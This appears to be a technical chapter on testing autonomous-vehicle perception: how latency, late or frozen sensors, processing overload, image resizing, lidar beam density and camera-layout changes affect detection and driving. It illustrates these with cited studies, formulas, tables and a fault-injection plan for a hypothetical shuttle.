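Delay can lower the score abruptly. Many tests accept a detection only if its overlap with the real object is at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the cyclist crosses in front of a stationary vehicle and her box is 1.8 m long, a perfectly drawn box has an overlap of 0.57 at 100 ms, 0.46 at 133 ms and 0.37 at 167 ms. The detector gets one hit in three moments, and each of the other two counts as both a missed object and a false detection. A less accurate detector that takes only 30 ms would be 17 cm off at every moment and could score higher.

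*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) points out that streaming evaluation also covers the choice of which frames to process. Processing fewer frames can make the outputs more current. With the same camera, a detector that needs 55 ms per frame and always starts immediately on the newest one processes 18 frames per second, and its outputs are on average 97 ms old when scored. If it instead waits for the next frame each time it finishes, it processes only 15 per second, but the average age falls to 83 ms because it never starts on a frame that is already old.

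Streaming accuracy is still an open-loop score. Pham Cong and Luong later scored the braking or steering decision that follows from a set of detections, but they left out delay. Closed-loop tests add delay while the model drives the vehicle.

### How much delay a driving model tolerates

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, ran such a closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator. Their model turns one camera's image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They tested two versions of the model, each with two image sizes, and drove 12 runs per setting, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic.

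| Added delay | Runs that completed the route | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 91.65–100% | 0–25% |
| 200 ms | 0–8.35% | 83–100% |

These percentages mean that at least 11 of 12 runs succeeded with up to 100 ms of added delay and at most one with 200 ms. Between those delays, some measures worsened before others. With full-size images and a delay of 150 ms, one version still completed 11 of its 12 runs, so a tester who counted only completed routes would have passed it. But 7 runs included a collision, compared with 1 at 100 ms, and the average number of lane crossings per route rose from 9.8 to 66.5.

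Longer braking distances probably explain little of this. At speed v, with braking deceleration a and delay L, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a) + v × L

At 10 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the braking distance is 8.3 m. A delay of 100 ms adds 1 m, and a delay of 200 ms adds 2 m. Late steering is a more likely cause than this added distance. The model corrects for a position that the car has already left, so the car overshoots and the next correction is late as well. The jump in lane crossings fits this explanation.

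The experiment does not establish 150 ms as a general limit, because the command rate changed along with the delay. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the car received 5 new commands per second instead of 20. The model-car experiment also varied delay and command rate together.

### Holding the last command or correcting it

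Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, came closer to separating the two. Their driving system, DIVA, first computes a route and a target speed from camera and lidar data. A small network then turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. On 52 difficult simulated routes, they slowed the perception part down to as few as 5 results per second and compared three ways of bridging the time between results:

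- **Holding the last command.** The car kept the same steering, throttle and brake until the next perception result. Its driving score collapsed at 5 results per second.
- **A fast correction path.** The small network ran 20 times per second. It reused the last perception result but received the car's current speed and rate of turn, and the software redrew the stored route from the car's current position. The driving score barely changed, and the distance from the lane centre grew only slowly.
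- **A conventional controller.** A simple feedback controller also ran 20 times per second on the redrawn route. It stayed close to the score it reached with full-rate perception.

Redrawing the route requires only geometry. Suppose a point on the route was 10 m straight ahead when the camera took the picture, and the car has since moved forward 2 m and turned 5° to the left. The point is now 8 m away and 0.7 m to the right of the car's centre line. If the car holds its old steering command instead, it keeps turning without correcting for this movement.

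A low perception rate was therefore not dangerous in itself on these routes. Unlike the full-rate runs, the slowed runs also had 100 ms of delay, and both correction methods handled the low rate and the delay together. Weng and Yun's model held its commands between updates and failed when it received 5 updates per second, so part of its failure at 200 ms may also come from holding commands. A developer who sees the same failure should try correcting the commands before buying a faster processor.

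But correction requires an accurate measurement of the car's own movement, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a wet road. It also adds no information about other road users. If the system produces 5 results per second with a 100 ms delay, up to 300 ms can pass before it first detects a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 m in that time.

General-purpose AI models have far longer delays. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four vision-language models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m cone course in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. The car kept following the last command until it expired or the model replaced it. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, in 5 minutes 22 seconds. Astra's median time from its previous action to a driving command was 4.9 s, compared with 22.2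 s for the slowest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 m since the frame on which the command was based. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 m in 4.9 s. Delay was only one cause of failure, since the models also misread which side of a cone line the lane was on. Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts.

### Aligning a late sensor

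A detector that fuses camera and lidar data normally trains on recordings in which both sensors measured the scene at nearly the same time. In operation, a busy processor or a network fault can make the lidar data older than the image by a time Δt. If the vehicle moves at 10 m/s and Δt is 0.25 s, the lidar points of a parked car are 2.5 m out of place. The software can remove this error by measuring how far the vehicle has moved. But the lidar points of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s will still be 1.25 m out of place after this correction, because it doesn't account for the cyclist's own motion.

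*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that estimates the missing motion. The network takes the detector's features from both sensors, arranges them on a top-down grid of the scene and predicts a velocity for each cell. The software multiplies each velocity by Δt and shifts the late features by the result. When the sensors are in step, Δt is zero, so the features don't shift.

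The test replaced the lidar data in nuScenes recordings with older sweeps. The table gives mAP for CMT, a camera-lidar detector. "Moving" objects are those travelling faster than 0.2 m/s.

| Version | All objects, in step | All, 0.25 s late | All, 0.5 s late | Moving, in step | Moving, 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.3 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| Own-motion correction | 70.3 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 36.8 | 11.9 |
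| Further training on late data | 68.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 30.0 |
| AsyncBEV | 69.8 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 |
| AsyncBEV, detector unchanged | 70.5 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 36.9 | 27.8 |

Correcting for the vehicle's own motion kept the score for static objects at 58.6 when the sensors were 0.5 s out of step, compared with 61.0 in step, but moving objects still lost two thirds of their score. A tester who looked only at the overall mAP of 54.1 would miss this loss, and moving objects are usually the more dangerous ones.

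Even small offsets lower detection scores. AsyncBEV scored 66.4 with lidar data 0.5 s late, still higher than the unmodified detector with data only 50 ms (one sweep) late. Missing a single lidar sweep therefore lowered the unmodified detector's score by at least 3.9 points.

Further training on late data, a form of data augmentation, is the simplest remedy. It worked well for CMT, although it lowered the score by 1.9 points when the sensors were in step. It failed for a second detector, UniBEV, whose score in step fell from 62.0 to 53.6. With lidar 0.5 s late, the retrained UniBEV scored 45.9, below the 48.2 it reached with own-motion correction alone. With AsyncBEV, UniBEV lost 1.2 points in step and scored 57.1 at 0.5 s. Training only the added network and leaving the detector unchanged avoided any loss in step for either detector but gave less protection at long offsets. The added network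 slowed CMT from 6.7 to 6.3 frames per second on a data-centre processor.

When CMT ignored the lidar and used only the cameras, it scored 38.3. That is better than fusing lidar data 0.5 s late without correction (24.8) but much worse than fusing it after correcting for the vehicle's own motion (54.1). For moving objects, however, cameras alone scored higher (14.7) than fusion with own-motion correction (11.9). If a system can correct only for its own motion, using very late lidar data therefore improves its results on parked cars but worsens them on moving ones.

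The effect of a delay also depends on which sensor is late. Camera images 0.5 s late reduced the unmodified CMT's score only from 70.3 to 61.2, because it relies mainly on lidar. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), found the same imbalance when it simulated frozen sensors by repeating old data in half of all frames. The best fusion detector in the comparison, TransFusion, fell from 66.9 to 33.4 mAP with a frozen lidar but only to 65.9 with a frozen camera. The small drop with a frozen camera is weak evidence of robustness, because adding the camera had hardly improved TransFusion in the first place.

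In that benchmark, the loss grew in proportion to the share of frozen frames. Training another detector, MVX-Net, on a mixture of simulated sensor faults raised its average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 but lowered its average score under lidar faults from 26.4 to 24.6.

AsyncBEV's results assume that the software has the correct Δt. If a frozen lidar attached fresh timestamps to old data, Δt would appear to be zero and the software would shift nothing. Clock errors cause smaller errors of the same kind. For example, a 20 ms clock error misplaces a car moving at 15 m/s by 30 cm. The experiments also delayed only one type of sensor at a time, and all six cameras shared one timestamp.

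### Crowded scenes and the slowest frames

Processing time can depend on what is in the scene. A lidar detector proposes many candidate boxes and compares them with each other to remove duplicates, so the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of candidates. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found that processing took longer when the detector reported more objects.

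In one test, Apollo received replayed nuScenes lidar data at 20 sweeps per second, one every 50 ms. Its lidar detector needed 116 ms per sweep on average, and the system dropped 52.7% of the sweeps. The detector would have been too slow on average even at Apollo's default rate of 10 sweeps per second, one every 100 ms.

Crowding slows some detectors more than others. When Pham and colleagues inserted copies of existing objects into the recordings, the average processing time of CenterPoint, the type of detector Autoware uses, rose by up to 11.5 ms. The average for PointPillars, the type Apollo uses, hardly changed. Random points scattered beside objects slowed PointPillars more, by up to 6.2 ms.

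A simulated drive with Autoware showed how a modest slowdown in processing can stop a car. In the original scenario, the car changed lane and reached its destination 60 m away in 30 s. Pham and colleagues then added four vehicles in the next lane. The share of frames that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped indefinitely, even when it could have changed lane safely. The detector was as accurate as before, but dropped frames left some objects undetected for more than a second, so the tracker deleted them. When the objects reappeared, they had no tracking history, so the system predicted their paths poorly and the planner kept replanning.

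This was one illustrative scenario. Isolated drops did much less harm in the recorded data, where the system never lost more than two frames in a row and the average error in predicted paths rose by at most 0.24 m. A tester should therefore report the longest run of dropped frames as well as the percentage of frames dropped.

The average processing time also doesn't show how long the slowest frames take. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for automotive computers that reports the 99.9th percentile for its driving tasks, which is the time within which the model finishes 99.9% of frames. At 20 frames per second, a frame in the slowest 0.1% occurs on average once every 50 s, so a vehicle in daily service will encounter one many times a day.

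SSD, one of the benchmark's detectors, averaged 73–76 ms on real 8-megapixel images, but its 99.9th percentile was 102–105 ms. It would therefore miss a 100 ms deadline on some frames, even though its average is about a quarter below that deadline. Shojaei and colleagues measured these times on a shared server, so the gap between the average and the 99.9th percentile could be larger or smaller in a vehicle. SSD's average time depends almost entirely on image size, but for a lidar detector that slows down in crowds, the tester has to measure the percentile in the busiest scenes of the operating domain.

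Rare slow frames also take a long time to measure. A recording of 10,000 frames contains only ten beyond the 99.9th percentile, and if all ten come from the same traffic jam, they amount to little more than one observation. Shojaei and colleagues chose the 99.9th percentile as a compromise that keeps a benchmark run to about a day. A percentile also doesn't show whether slow frames occur close together, which matters for them as it does for missed detections.

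### Queueing, dropping frames or shrinking images

When frames arrive faster than the model can process them, the system can queue them, drop some or make each one cheaper to process.

When sweeps are queued, the delay keeps growing as long as they arrive faster than the detector can process them. If 20 sweeps arrive per second and the detector processes 8.5, as in the Apollo replay, the queue grows by 11.5 sweeps per second. After ten seconds, 115 sweeps are waiting, and a new one will wait 13.5 s. A single slow frame also delays the frames after it. If a detector that normally needs 40 ms of every 50 ms interval takes 150 ms once, it falls 100 ms behind and needs ten more frames to catch up.

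Apollo and Autoware avoid this by processing only the newest frame and dropping the others. In the example of a single slow frame, dropping two frames removes the backlog at once. Under lasting overload, with 118 ms of processing per sweep, each result is at most 168 ms old when it is ready. However, dropping frames makes the input rate lower and irregular. The gaps between processed sweeps alternate between 100 and 150 ms instead of staying at 50 ms, so a multi-frame model that assumes even spacing will estimate wrong velocities.

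Shrinking the image reduces the computation per frame. In a convolutional network, the type that Weng and Yun used, computation is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so an image with 75% of the width and height needs about 56% of the computation. The lost detail most affects small objects such as traffic lights, so Weng and Yun trained one network to handle both full-size and smaller images. The network shares most of its parameters between the two sizes but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, because image size changes the averages and variances of its internal values. The car normally used small images, switched to full size within 5 m of a traffic light and switched back once it was more than 15 m away.

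| Computer | Images | Added delay | Runs with a collision | Red lights run, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Always small | 50 ms | 2 of 12 | 42 |
| Faster | Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 of 12 | 15 |
| Faster | Always full size | 100 ms | 1 of 12 | 14 |
| Slower | Always small | 100 ms | 3 of 12 | 43 |
| Slower | Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 of 12 | 17 |
| Slower | Always full size | 150 ms | 7 of 12 | 18 |

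With switching, the simulated car ran about as few red lights as with full-size images and had no collisions. With 12 runs each, the difference between 0 and 3 collisions could be chance, but a difference between 0 and 7 is unlikely to be. Weng and Yun set the delays by hand instead of measuring them on a car's computer, and the simulator supplied the distance to each traffic light, which a real car could take from a map. Location, not overload, triggered their switch. A system that shrinks its images whenever it falls behind may do so at a crowded junction, where small objects matter most.

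Larger images do not always lead to better decisions either. Pham Cong and Luong ran the same detectors on small and larger images and passed the results to braking controllers and path planners. The larger image made the decision worse in 34–62% of the frames where it changed the decision's quality, depending on the dataset and the controller. In one frame, the detector found a bus only in the larger image, but the software miscalculated its position and the controller braked hard for a vehicle that was not in the car's path.

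In Pham Cong and Luong's test across all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, using the larger image for every frame did not reliably reduce braking errors. An ideal selector that used it for at most one frame in five would have removed 31% of the loss, but it would have to compare both results with the true scene, which is impossible on the road. Most of the learned selectors that could run in a vehicle lost their advantage once the test included their computing time. A fixed rule based on a map is a more practical starting point.

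### Faults to inject before deployment

The imaginary shuttle specified earlier takes a frame every 50 ms and permits a delay of up to 150 ms. Its developer could inject the faults below, first in a simulator and then on a closed track.

| Fault | How to inject it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | Add 25 ms at a time until the total passes 150 ms, and keep the command rate at 20 per second | Collisions, lane crossings and stopping distance |
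| A long gap | Block all perception results for 0.2, 0.5 and 1 s while a pedestrian crosses | Error in her predicted position, and whether the tracker deletes her |
| Late lidar | Deliver sweeps 50, 100 and 250 ms late with correct timestamps | Position errors, separately for static and moving objects |
| Wrong timestamps | Deliver the same late sweeps marked as current | The same errors, and whether any alarm responds |
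| Frozen lidar | Repeat one sweep with fresh timestamps | Time until the system stops relying on it |
| Overload | Replay the busiest recorded scenes, with extra objects, on the shuttle's own computer at its highest permitted temperature | The 99.9th percentile of delay, and the longest run of frames above 150 ms |

The developer should run the constant-delay test twice, once with the last command held between perception results and once with a controller that corrects the command 20 times per second. If only the first version fails, the fault lies in the control software. If both fail at the same delay, the shuttle needs faster perception or a lower speed limit. If the developer lowers the speed limit, they have to repeat the tests, because the distance the shuttle travels between frames changes too.

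## Testing a change in input size

Input size may change because a vehicle shrinks its images to process them faster, or because an operator fits a new camera, buys a cheaper lidar or moves the sensors to another vehicle. Such a change can affect the image resolution (how many pixels the picture has), the apparent size of objects (how many pixels each one covers), the density of lidar points, and the number and placement of the sensors. Each needs its own test because one can change without the others. For example, a longer lens makes every object look larger without changing the image resolution.

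### How tall an object is in pixels

Light from a pedestrian's head and feet passes through the lens and lands on the image sensor. The triangle outside the camera, with the pedestrian's height H and distance Z, has the same proportions as the triangle inside it, with the image height h and the focal length f. So h/f = H/Z, and

h = fH/Z

If f is in pixels, so is h. For an image W pixels wide with a horizontal field of view θ, f = W / (2 tan(θ/2)).

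With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m pedestrian at 40 m is 42.5 pixels tall. Halving the image's width and height halves f, so the pedestrian is about 21 pixels tall, the same as a pedestrian at 80 m in the original image. A wider lens also makes the pedestrian smaller, even if the resolution stays the same. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, widening the field of view from 65° to 90° lowers f from about 1,005 to 640 pixels, and the pedestrian at 40 m shrinks from 43 pixels to 27.

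### Why resizing does not restore detail

Many systems resize every image to the dimensions the model expects, which corrects the apparent size of objects but doesn't restore missing detail. If the software enlarges a 960 × 540 picture to 1920 × 1080, the pedestrian at 40 m is 42 pixels tall again. But a leg 15 cm wide covered only 1.9 pixels in the small picture, compared with 3.75 in a full-size one. Where a leg and the gap beside it fell into the same pixel, the camera recorded their average, and enlarging the picture can't separate them. Resizing can also distort shapes. Stretching a 1280 × 960 picture to 1920 × 1080 makes every pedestrian a third wider relative to her height.

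A convolutional network can process images of almost any size because it slides the same small filters across the whole image, but it can lose accuracy when that size differs from the one it was trained on. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained it on images 224 pixels wide from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it at other sizes.

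| Width of test image | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best test size was larger than the training size because the software prepared training and test images differently. In training, it cut out a random part of each photograph and resized it to 224 pixels, which often enlarged the object. In testing, it used most of the photograph, so objects appeared on average 0.80 times as large as in training. Testing at 288 pixels made them about as large as they were in training.

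Image size also changes the network's internal values. Before its final classifier, ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel image but only 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel one. With so few cells, 29.8% of the averages were exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at 224 pixels, and 11.9% were above 2, compared with 1.2%. The classifier had not been trained to handle such values. Further training only the last layers at the test size raised accuracy at 320 pixels from 78.3% to 79.8%.

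Most detectors do not average over the whole image, so the second problem should affect them less. The first problem still affects them, because a detector also has to learn what a pedestrian looks like at each size.

### Training one model at several resolutions

In Weng and Yun's simulated drives, the car ran more red lights with images at 75% of the full width and height. Each version of the model had received further training at the image size it used, so the cause was probably missing detail rather than an unfamiliar size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30 cm traffic-light lamp 40 m away is 7.5 pixels wide in the full-size image and 5.6 in the smaller one. The effect on lane keeping is less clear, because Weng and Yun report no significant change in lane crossings in their results but list an increase in their conclusion.

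The researchers adapted an existing model to both image sizes without its original training images, using 50,000 frames from another simulated dataset. In each training step, the software resized the same images to both sizes and ran the network on each, with separate normalisation statistics for each size. It then averaged the two losses and updated the shared parameters once. An additional loss penalised outputs that differed from those of the original model at full size. The layers that select the driving command stayed fixed.

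The shared model completed all 12 runs at both sizes. In the town absent from the original training data, it had one collision in six runs with small images and two with full-size images. Two separate models, one per size, had one collision each, and the original model had none. Six runs are too few to tell whether these differences are real, but they show no large drop in performance from sharing one network.

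A developer should still check accuracy at the smallest input size separately after training one model on several sizes. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) found that training image classifiers jointly across resolutions raised accuracy at high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest. Both effects weakened when objects appeared at more similar sizes in training and testing.

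### How lidar points thin out

A spinning lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If the pulses are Δθ apart horizontally and Δφ vertically, in radians, an object of width W and height H at distance Z receives about

N = WH / (Z² × Δθ × Δφ)

points. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points. Halving the number of beams over the same vertical angle leaves half. The table applies the formula to a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall, with pulses 0.2° apart horizontally.

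| Distance | 128 beams over 45° | 64 beams over 45° | 16 beams over 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 98 points | 49 points | 17 points |
| 40 m | 25 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 60 m | 11 points | 5 points | 2 points |

Halving the number of lidar beams leaves as many points on a pedestrian as moving the pedestrian to 1.4 times the distance, but the points form a different pattern. Greater distance reduces the number of both rows and columns, whereas removing beams reduces only the number of rows. Training a detector on distant pedestrians therefore doesn't expose it to the exact pattern that a cheaper lidar with fewer beams produces.

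In *RESOLVE*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how point density affects detection of the same traffic. They mounted lidars with 16, 64 and 128 beams side by side at two corners of an intersection in Arizona and used the same labels for all of them. When they trained and tested the detector Voxel Mamba on the same type of lidar, it reached an mAP of 85.7 with 16 beams, 94.9 with 64 and 95.4 with 128.

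Accuracy fell much more when models were tested with a different number of beams than they were trained on. The model trained on 128 beams lost 4.6% with 64 beams but 40% with 16, which left an mAP of roughly 56. A model trained on 16 beams reached 85.7 on 16-beam data, so only about 10 of the 40 points lost are due to missing information, and retraining could recover the other 30. More surprisingly, the model trained on 16 beams also lost 40% when it received denser data, although that data contained more information about every object.

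Density may not explain all of this. The 64- and 128-beam lidars are nearly identical models from one manufacturer, while the 16-beam lidar comes from another and covers a narrower vertical angle. Both 40% losses therefore involve a change of manufacturer, unlike the small loss. The lidars also stood on poles at a single intersection, so losses on a vehicle could be larger or smaller. Ding and colleagues found that mismatched lidars hurt camera-lidar detectors even more.

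### Separating point density from car dimensions

Comparisons between public datasets are harder to interpret because the cars differ as well as the lidars. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on KITTI, a German dataset, and tested it on four others recorded mostly in the US. The table gives average precision for cars up to 70 m away, including largely hidden ones. A detection counted only if its 3D box and the real one had an intersection over union of at least 0.7.

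| Test dataset | Trained on KITTI | KITTI cars resized | Ten labelled scenes added | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 67.7 |

The detector usually found the American cars but drew boxes that were too small. For the "resized" column, Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in average car length, width and height between the two datasets. They resized every KITTI car's box, and the lidar points inside it, by that difference and trained the detector further on the result. This closed 60–72% of the gap to a detector trained on the test dataset, without using any labelled scenes from the new place. Adding the difference to the predicted boxes did not work, because the detector had already partly adjusted to the larger cars.

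The last column shows the effect of point density. A car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many lidar points as one in nuScenes, which used a single 32-beam lidar, and correcting the cars' dimensions doesn't add points. Detectors trained and tested on the same dataset scored 67.7 on Waymo and 20.5 on nuScenes. The relative difference grows with distance. The Waymo score was about 3.3 times the nuScenes score overall and 4.5 times the nuScenes score between 50 and 70 m (41.1 compared with 9.1).

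The detector trained on nuScenes scored 29.0 on Waymo, higher than on its own dataset. This seems to contradict the drop in performance that Ding and colleagues found when moving from sparse to dense data, possibly because PointRCNN resamples its input to give every scene and every candidate object the same number of points, which hides part of the change in density. The effect of a lidar upgrade may therefore depend as much on the detector as on the lidar.

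Developers can also reduce the mismatch by changing the training data. *LiDAR Distillation* (2022) removes beams from dense recordings until their density matches that of the new sensor. This works when the new lidar is sparser than the old one. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) covers transfers in either direction. It adds labelled points accumulated over several sweeps to the training targets, which gives nuScenes about 3.5 times as many labelled points. The method improved the classification of individual points by 7–8% on transfers between nuScenes and Waymo but did not beat an earlier method on transfers involving KITTI.

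Pooling all available recordings does not reliably improve a detector. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained jointly on several lidar datasets did worse than detectors trained on each dataset alone.

### Moving, adding and removing cameras

Changing the lens can cause a concept shift if the model judges distance from apparent size and doesn't receive the focal length. In the earlier example, the pedestrian at 40 m shrank to 27 pixels with the 90° lens. With the 65° lens, she would appear that size at 63 m. A model trained with the narrower lens would therefore place her 23 m too far away, even if it recognised her perfectly.

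Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, replayed identical simulated drives with 14 camera layouts. Five were variants of one base layout, with the cameras rotated, moved, fitted with 90° instead of 65° lenses, reduced to six or increased to ten. The others belonged to vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. Three of the four detectors tested lost nearly all their accuracy when the field of view changed. The fourth, Fast-BEV, was much less accurate to begin with.

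Bader and colleagues trained one detector, BEVFusion, on parts of six layouts, using as much data in total as they used to train a detector on a single layout. On three unseen layouts, it scored 38%, 48% and 71% lower than detectors trained on those layouts. The detectors were weak even on familiar layouts, with an average mAP of at most 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages may not apply to a mature system. The experiment did not test whether more data from each layout would help.

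Bader and colleagues propose a distance between two camera layouts to predict which transfers will be hardest. The calculation pairs the most similar cameras, adds up their differences in position, direction and field of view, and includes a penalty if the layouts have different numbers of cameras. On layouts not used to tune the distance, its ranking agreed fairly well with the measured losses for three detectors (rank correlations of 0.72–0.80) but not for Fast-BEV (0.10).

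The paper concludes from the fitted weights that camera position matters most. However, the weights combine metres with angles, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Leaving out one factor at a time is more informative. Leaving out field of view lowered the correlation by about 0.4 for two detectors, and leaving out position lowered it by 0.58 for a third, PETR. A developer can use the measure to choose which layouts to test first, but not to show that a layout is safe.

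Two recent methods are meant to make the model less dependent on the camera layout. *CoIn3D* (2026) generates training images from many virtual camera arrangements. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) adds estimated 3D positions to a driving model's image features, so that the model relies less on where they appear in the picture. Moving from a car to a delivery robot, with its low camera, changes the layout more than most moves between cars do.

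### The distance at which detection stays reliable

A detector's average score depends on how far away the recorded objects are. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian up to 60 m away and none beyond. Its recall is 100% if all the recorded pedestrians are within 60 m, and 50% if they are spread evenly up to 120 m. The operator needs to know the 60 m limit, which neither recall figure shows.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, define a measure of that distance. For each frame, they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the real one, which gives a quality score y between 0 and 1. They fit a smooth curve for the average of y at each distance and estimate how much y fluctuates around it, separately for each stretch of distance in which the fluctuation is roughly constant. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD)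 is then

PCD = max{x : P(y > y₀) > p₀}

This is the greatest distance x at which the quality y exceeds a chosen level y₀ with a probability above a chosen threshold p₀. Suppose two detectors both average 0.6 at 50 m, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If y follows a normal distribution, as Jiang and colleagues assume, the first detector exceeds 0.5 in 84% of frames and the second in 69%. With y₀ = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.8, only the first meets the criterion at 50 m.

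*Perception Characteristics Distance* reports tests of general-purpose detectors on a track in Virginia, with a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m. The full results include these for clear daylight. The distances in these results are averages over many combinations of y₀ and p₀, and AP is average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Car: distance | Car: AP | Pedestrian: distance | Pedestrian: AP |
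|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 0.511 | 25.3 m | 0.135 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 0.553 | 22.4 m | 0.071 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 m | 0.401 | 13.5 m | 0.035 |
| DyHead | 71.0 m | 0.533 | 22.4 m | 0.093 |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 0.421 | 27.4 m | 0.099 |

Grounding DINO has the best AP for cars, but Deformable DETR detects them reliably 12 m further away. GLIP has the shortest reliable detection distance of the five models for cars but the longest for pedestrians. Every model's distance for pedestrians is less than half its distance for cars. The two are of similar height, but a car is much wider and so covers more pixels.

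For a deployment decision, the tester should choose the quality level y₀ and the required probability p₀ instead of averaging over them. At p₀ = 0.5, fluctuation has no effect on the result, because a normally distributed score exceeds its own average half the time. Below 0.5, more fluctuation improves the result. For example, with an average score of 0.4 and p₀ = 0.3, a detector passes the 0.5 quality level if its standard deviation is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.1. A value such as p₀ = 0.9 avoids both problems.

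The formula also uses the greatest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at a shorter one, so a tester should look for the shortest distance at which it fails. Jiang and colleagues scored only the most confident box in each frame, so the measure ignores false detections among the other boxes.

The operator can then compare the result with the vehicle's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 150 ms and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a shuttle needs 18 m to stop. The distances in the table are not suitable for this comparison, because they are averages for detectors that were not trained on images from the track, and each comes from about 280 frames of one object.

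### Waymo's change of sensors

Waymo's move from its fifth to its sixth generation of hardware changed camera resolution, lidar and sensor layout together. According to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, the number of cameras fell from 29 to 13 and the number of lidars from five to four, while the number of radars stayed at six. Waymo confirms that it now uses less than half as many cameras, each with 17 megapixels. It also redesigned how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes the returns. The fifth generation ran on the Jaguar I-PACE, and the sixth is for the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

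Waymo has disclosed little about how it reuses old data. When it introduced the new hardware in 2024, it wrote that the system learns from the whole fleet's experience, including that of earlier hardware, and that this "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models. It did not explain how it converts old recordings, how many miles this saves or how accurate the models are with and without the old data. By the time of the announcement, Waymo had driven the new sensors thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation.

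Waymo drove the nearly 200 million driverless miles it cited in February 2026 before its sixth-generation system began driving without a person at the wheel. Those miles are strong evidence of the company's experience but only indirect evidence about the new sensors. A customer or regulator could ask for the results of three models on recordings from the new sensors, one trained only on old data, one only on new data and one on both. The old data helps only if the model trained on both beats the one trained only on new data.

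### A test matrix for resolution, distance and layout

The imaginary shuttle's camera has a focal length of 1,660 pixels. The shuttle's developer wants to know whether a cheaper camera with half the resolution would be good enough, and whether the camera could be mounted 40 cm lower. The table gives recall for adult pedestrians, with their height in pixels in brackets. The recall values are invented to show how to read such a table.

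| Image | Camera position | 20 m | 35 m | 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | As in training | 99% (141) | 97% (81) | 90% (40) |
| 960 × 540 | As in training | 97% (71) | 89% (40) | 41% (20) |
| 960 × 540, enlarged to 1920 × 1080 | As in training | 98% (141) | 93% (81) | 55% (40) |
| 1920 × 1080 | 40 cm lower | 98% (141) | 95% (81) | 84% (40) |
| 960 × 540 | 40 cm lower | 94% (71) | 79% (40) | 22% (20) |

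A pedestrian is 40 pixels tall at 70 m in the full-size image and at 35 m in the small one. Recall is almost equal in these two cases (90% and 89%), so height in pixels explains most of the loss in recall. At 70 m, enlarging the small image recovers 14 of the 49 percentage points lost. The developer can train a reference model on small images, as in the test of input rate, to find out how much of the other 35 points can be recovered.

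Each change also does more harm when combined with the other. Lowering the camera causes a drop of 6 points at 70 m with the full-size image but 19 with the small one, so testing each change alone would overstate how well the cheaper, lower camera performs.

The developer can make the small images from existing recordings by averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels, but should confirm the result with the actual camera, because its lens and noise will differ. The lower position needs new recordings, ideally made with both cameras on the same vehicle at the same time. For all cells, the developer should use the confidence threshold that the shuttle will use on the road and report the number of false detections beside the recall, because lowering the threshold would raise recall in every cell.

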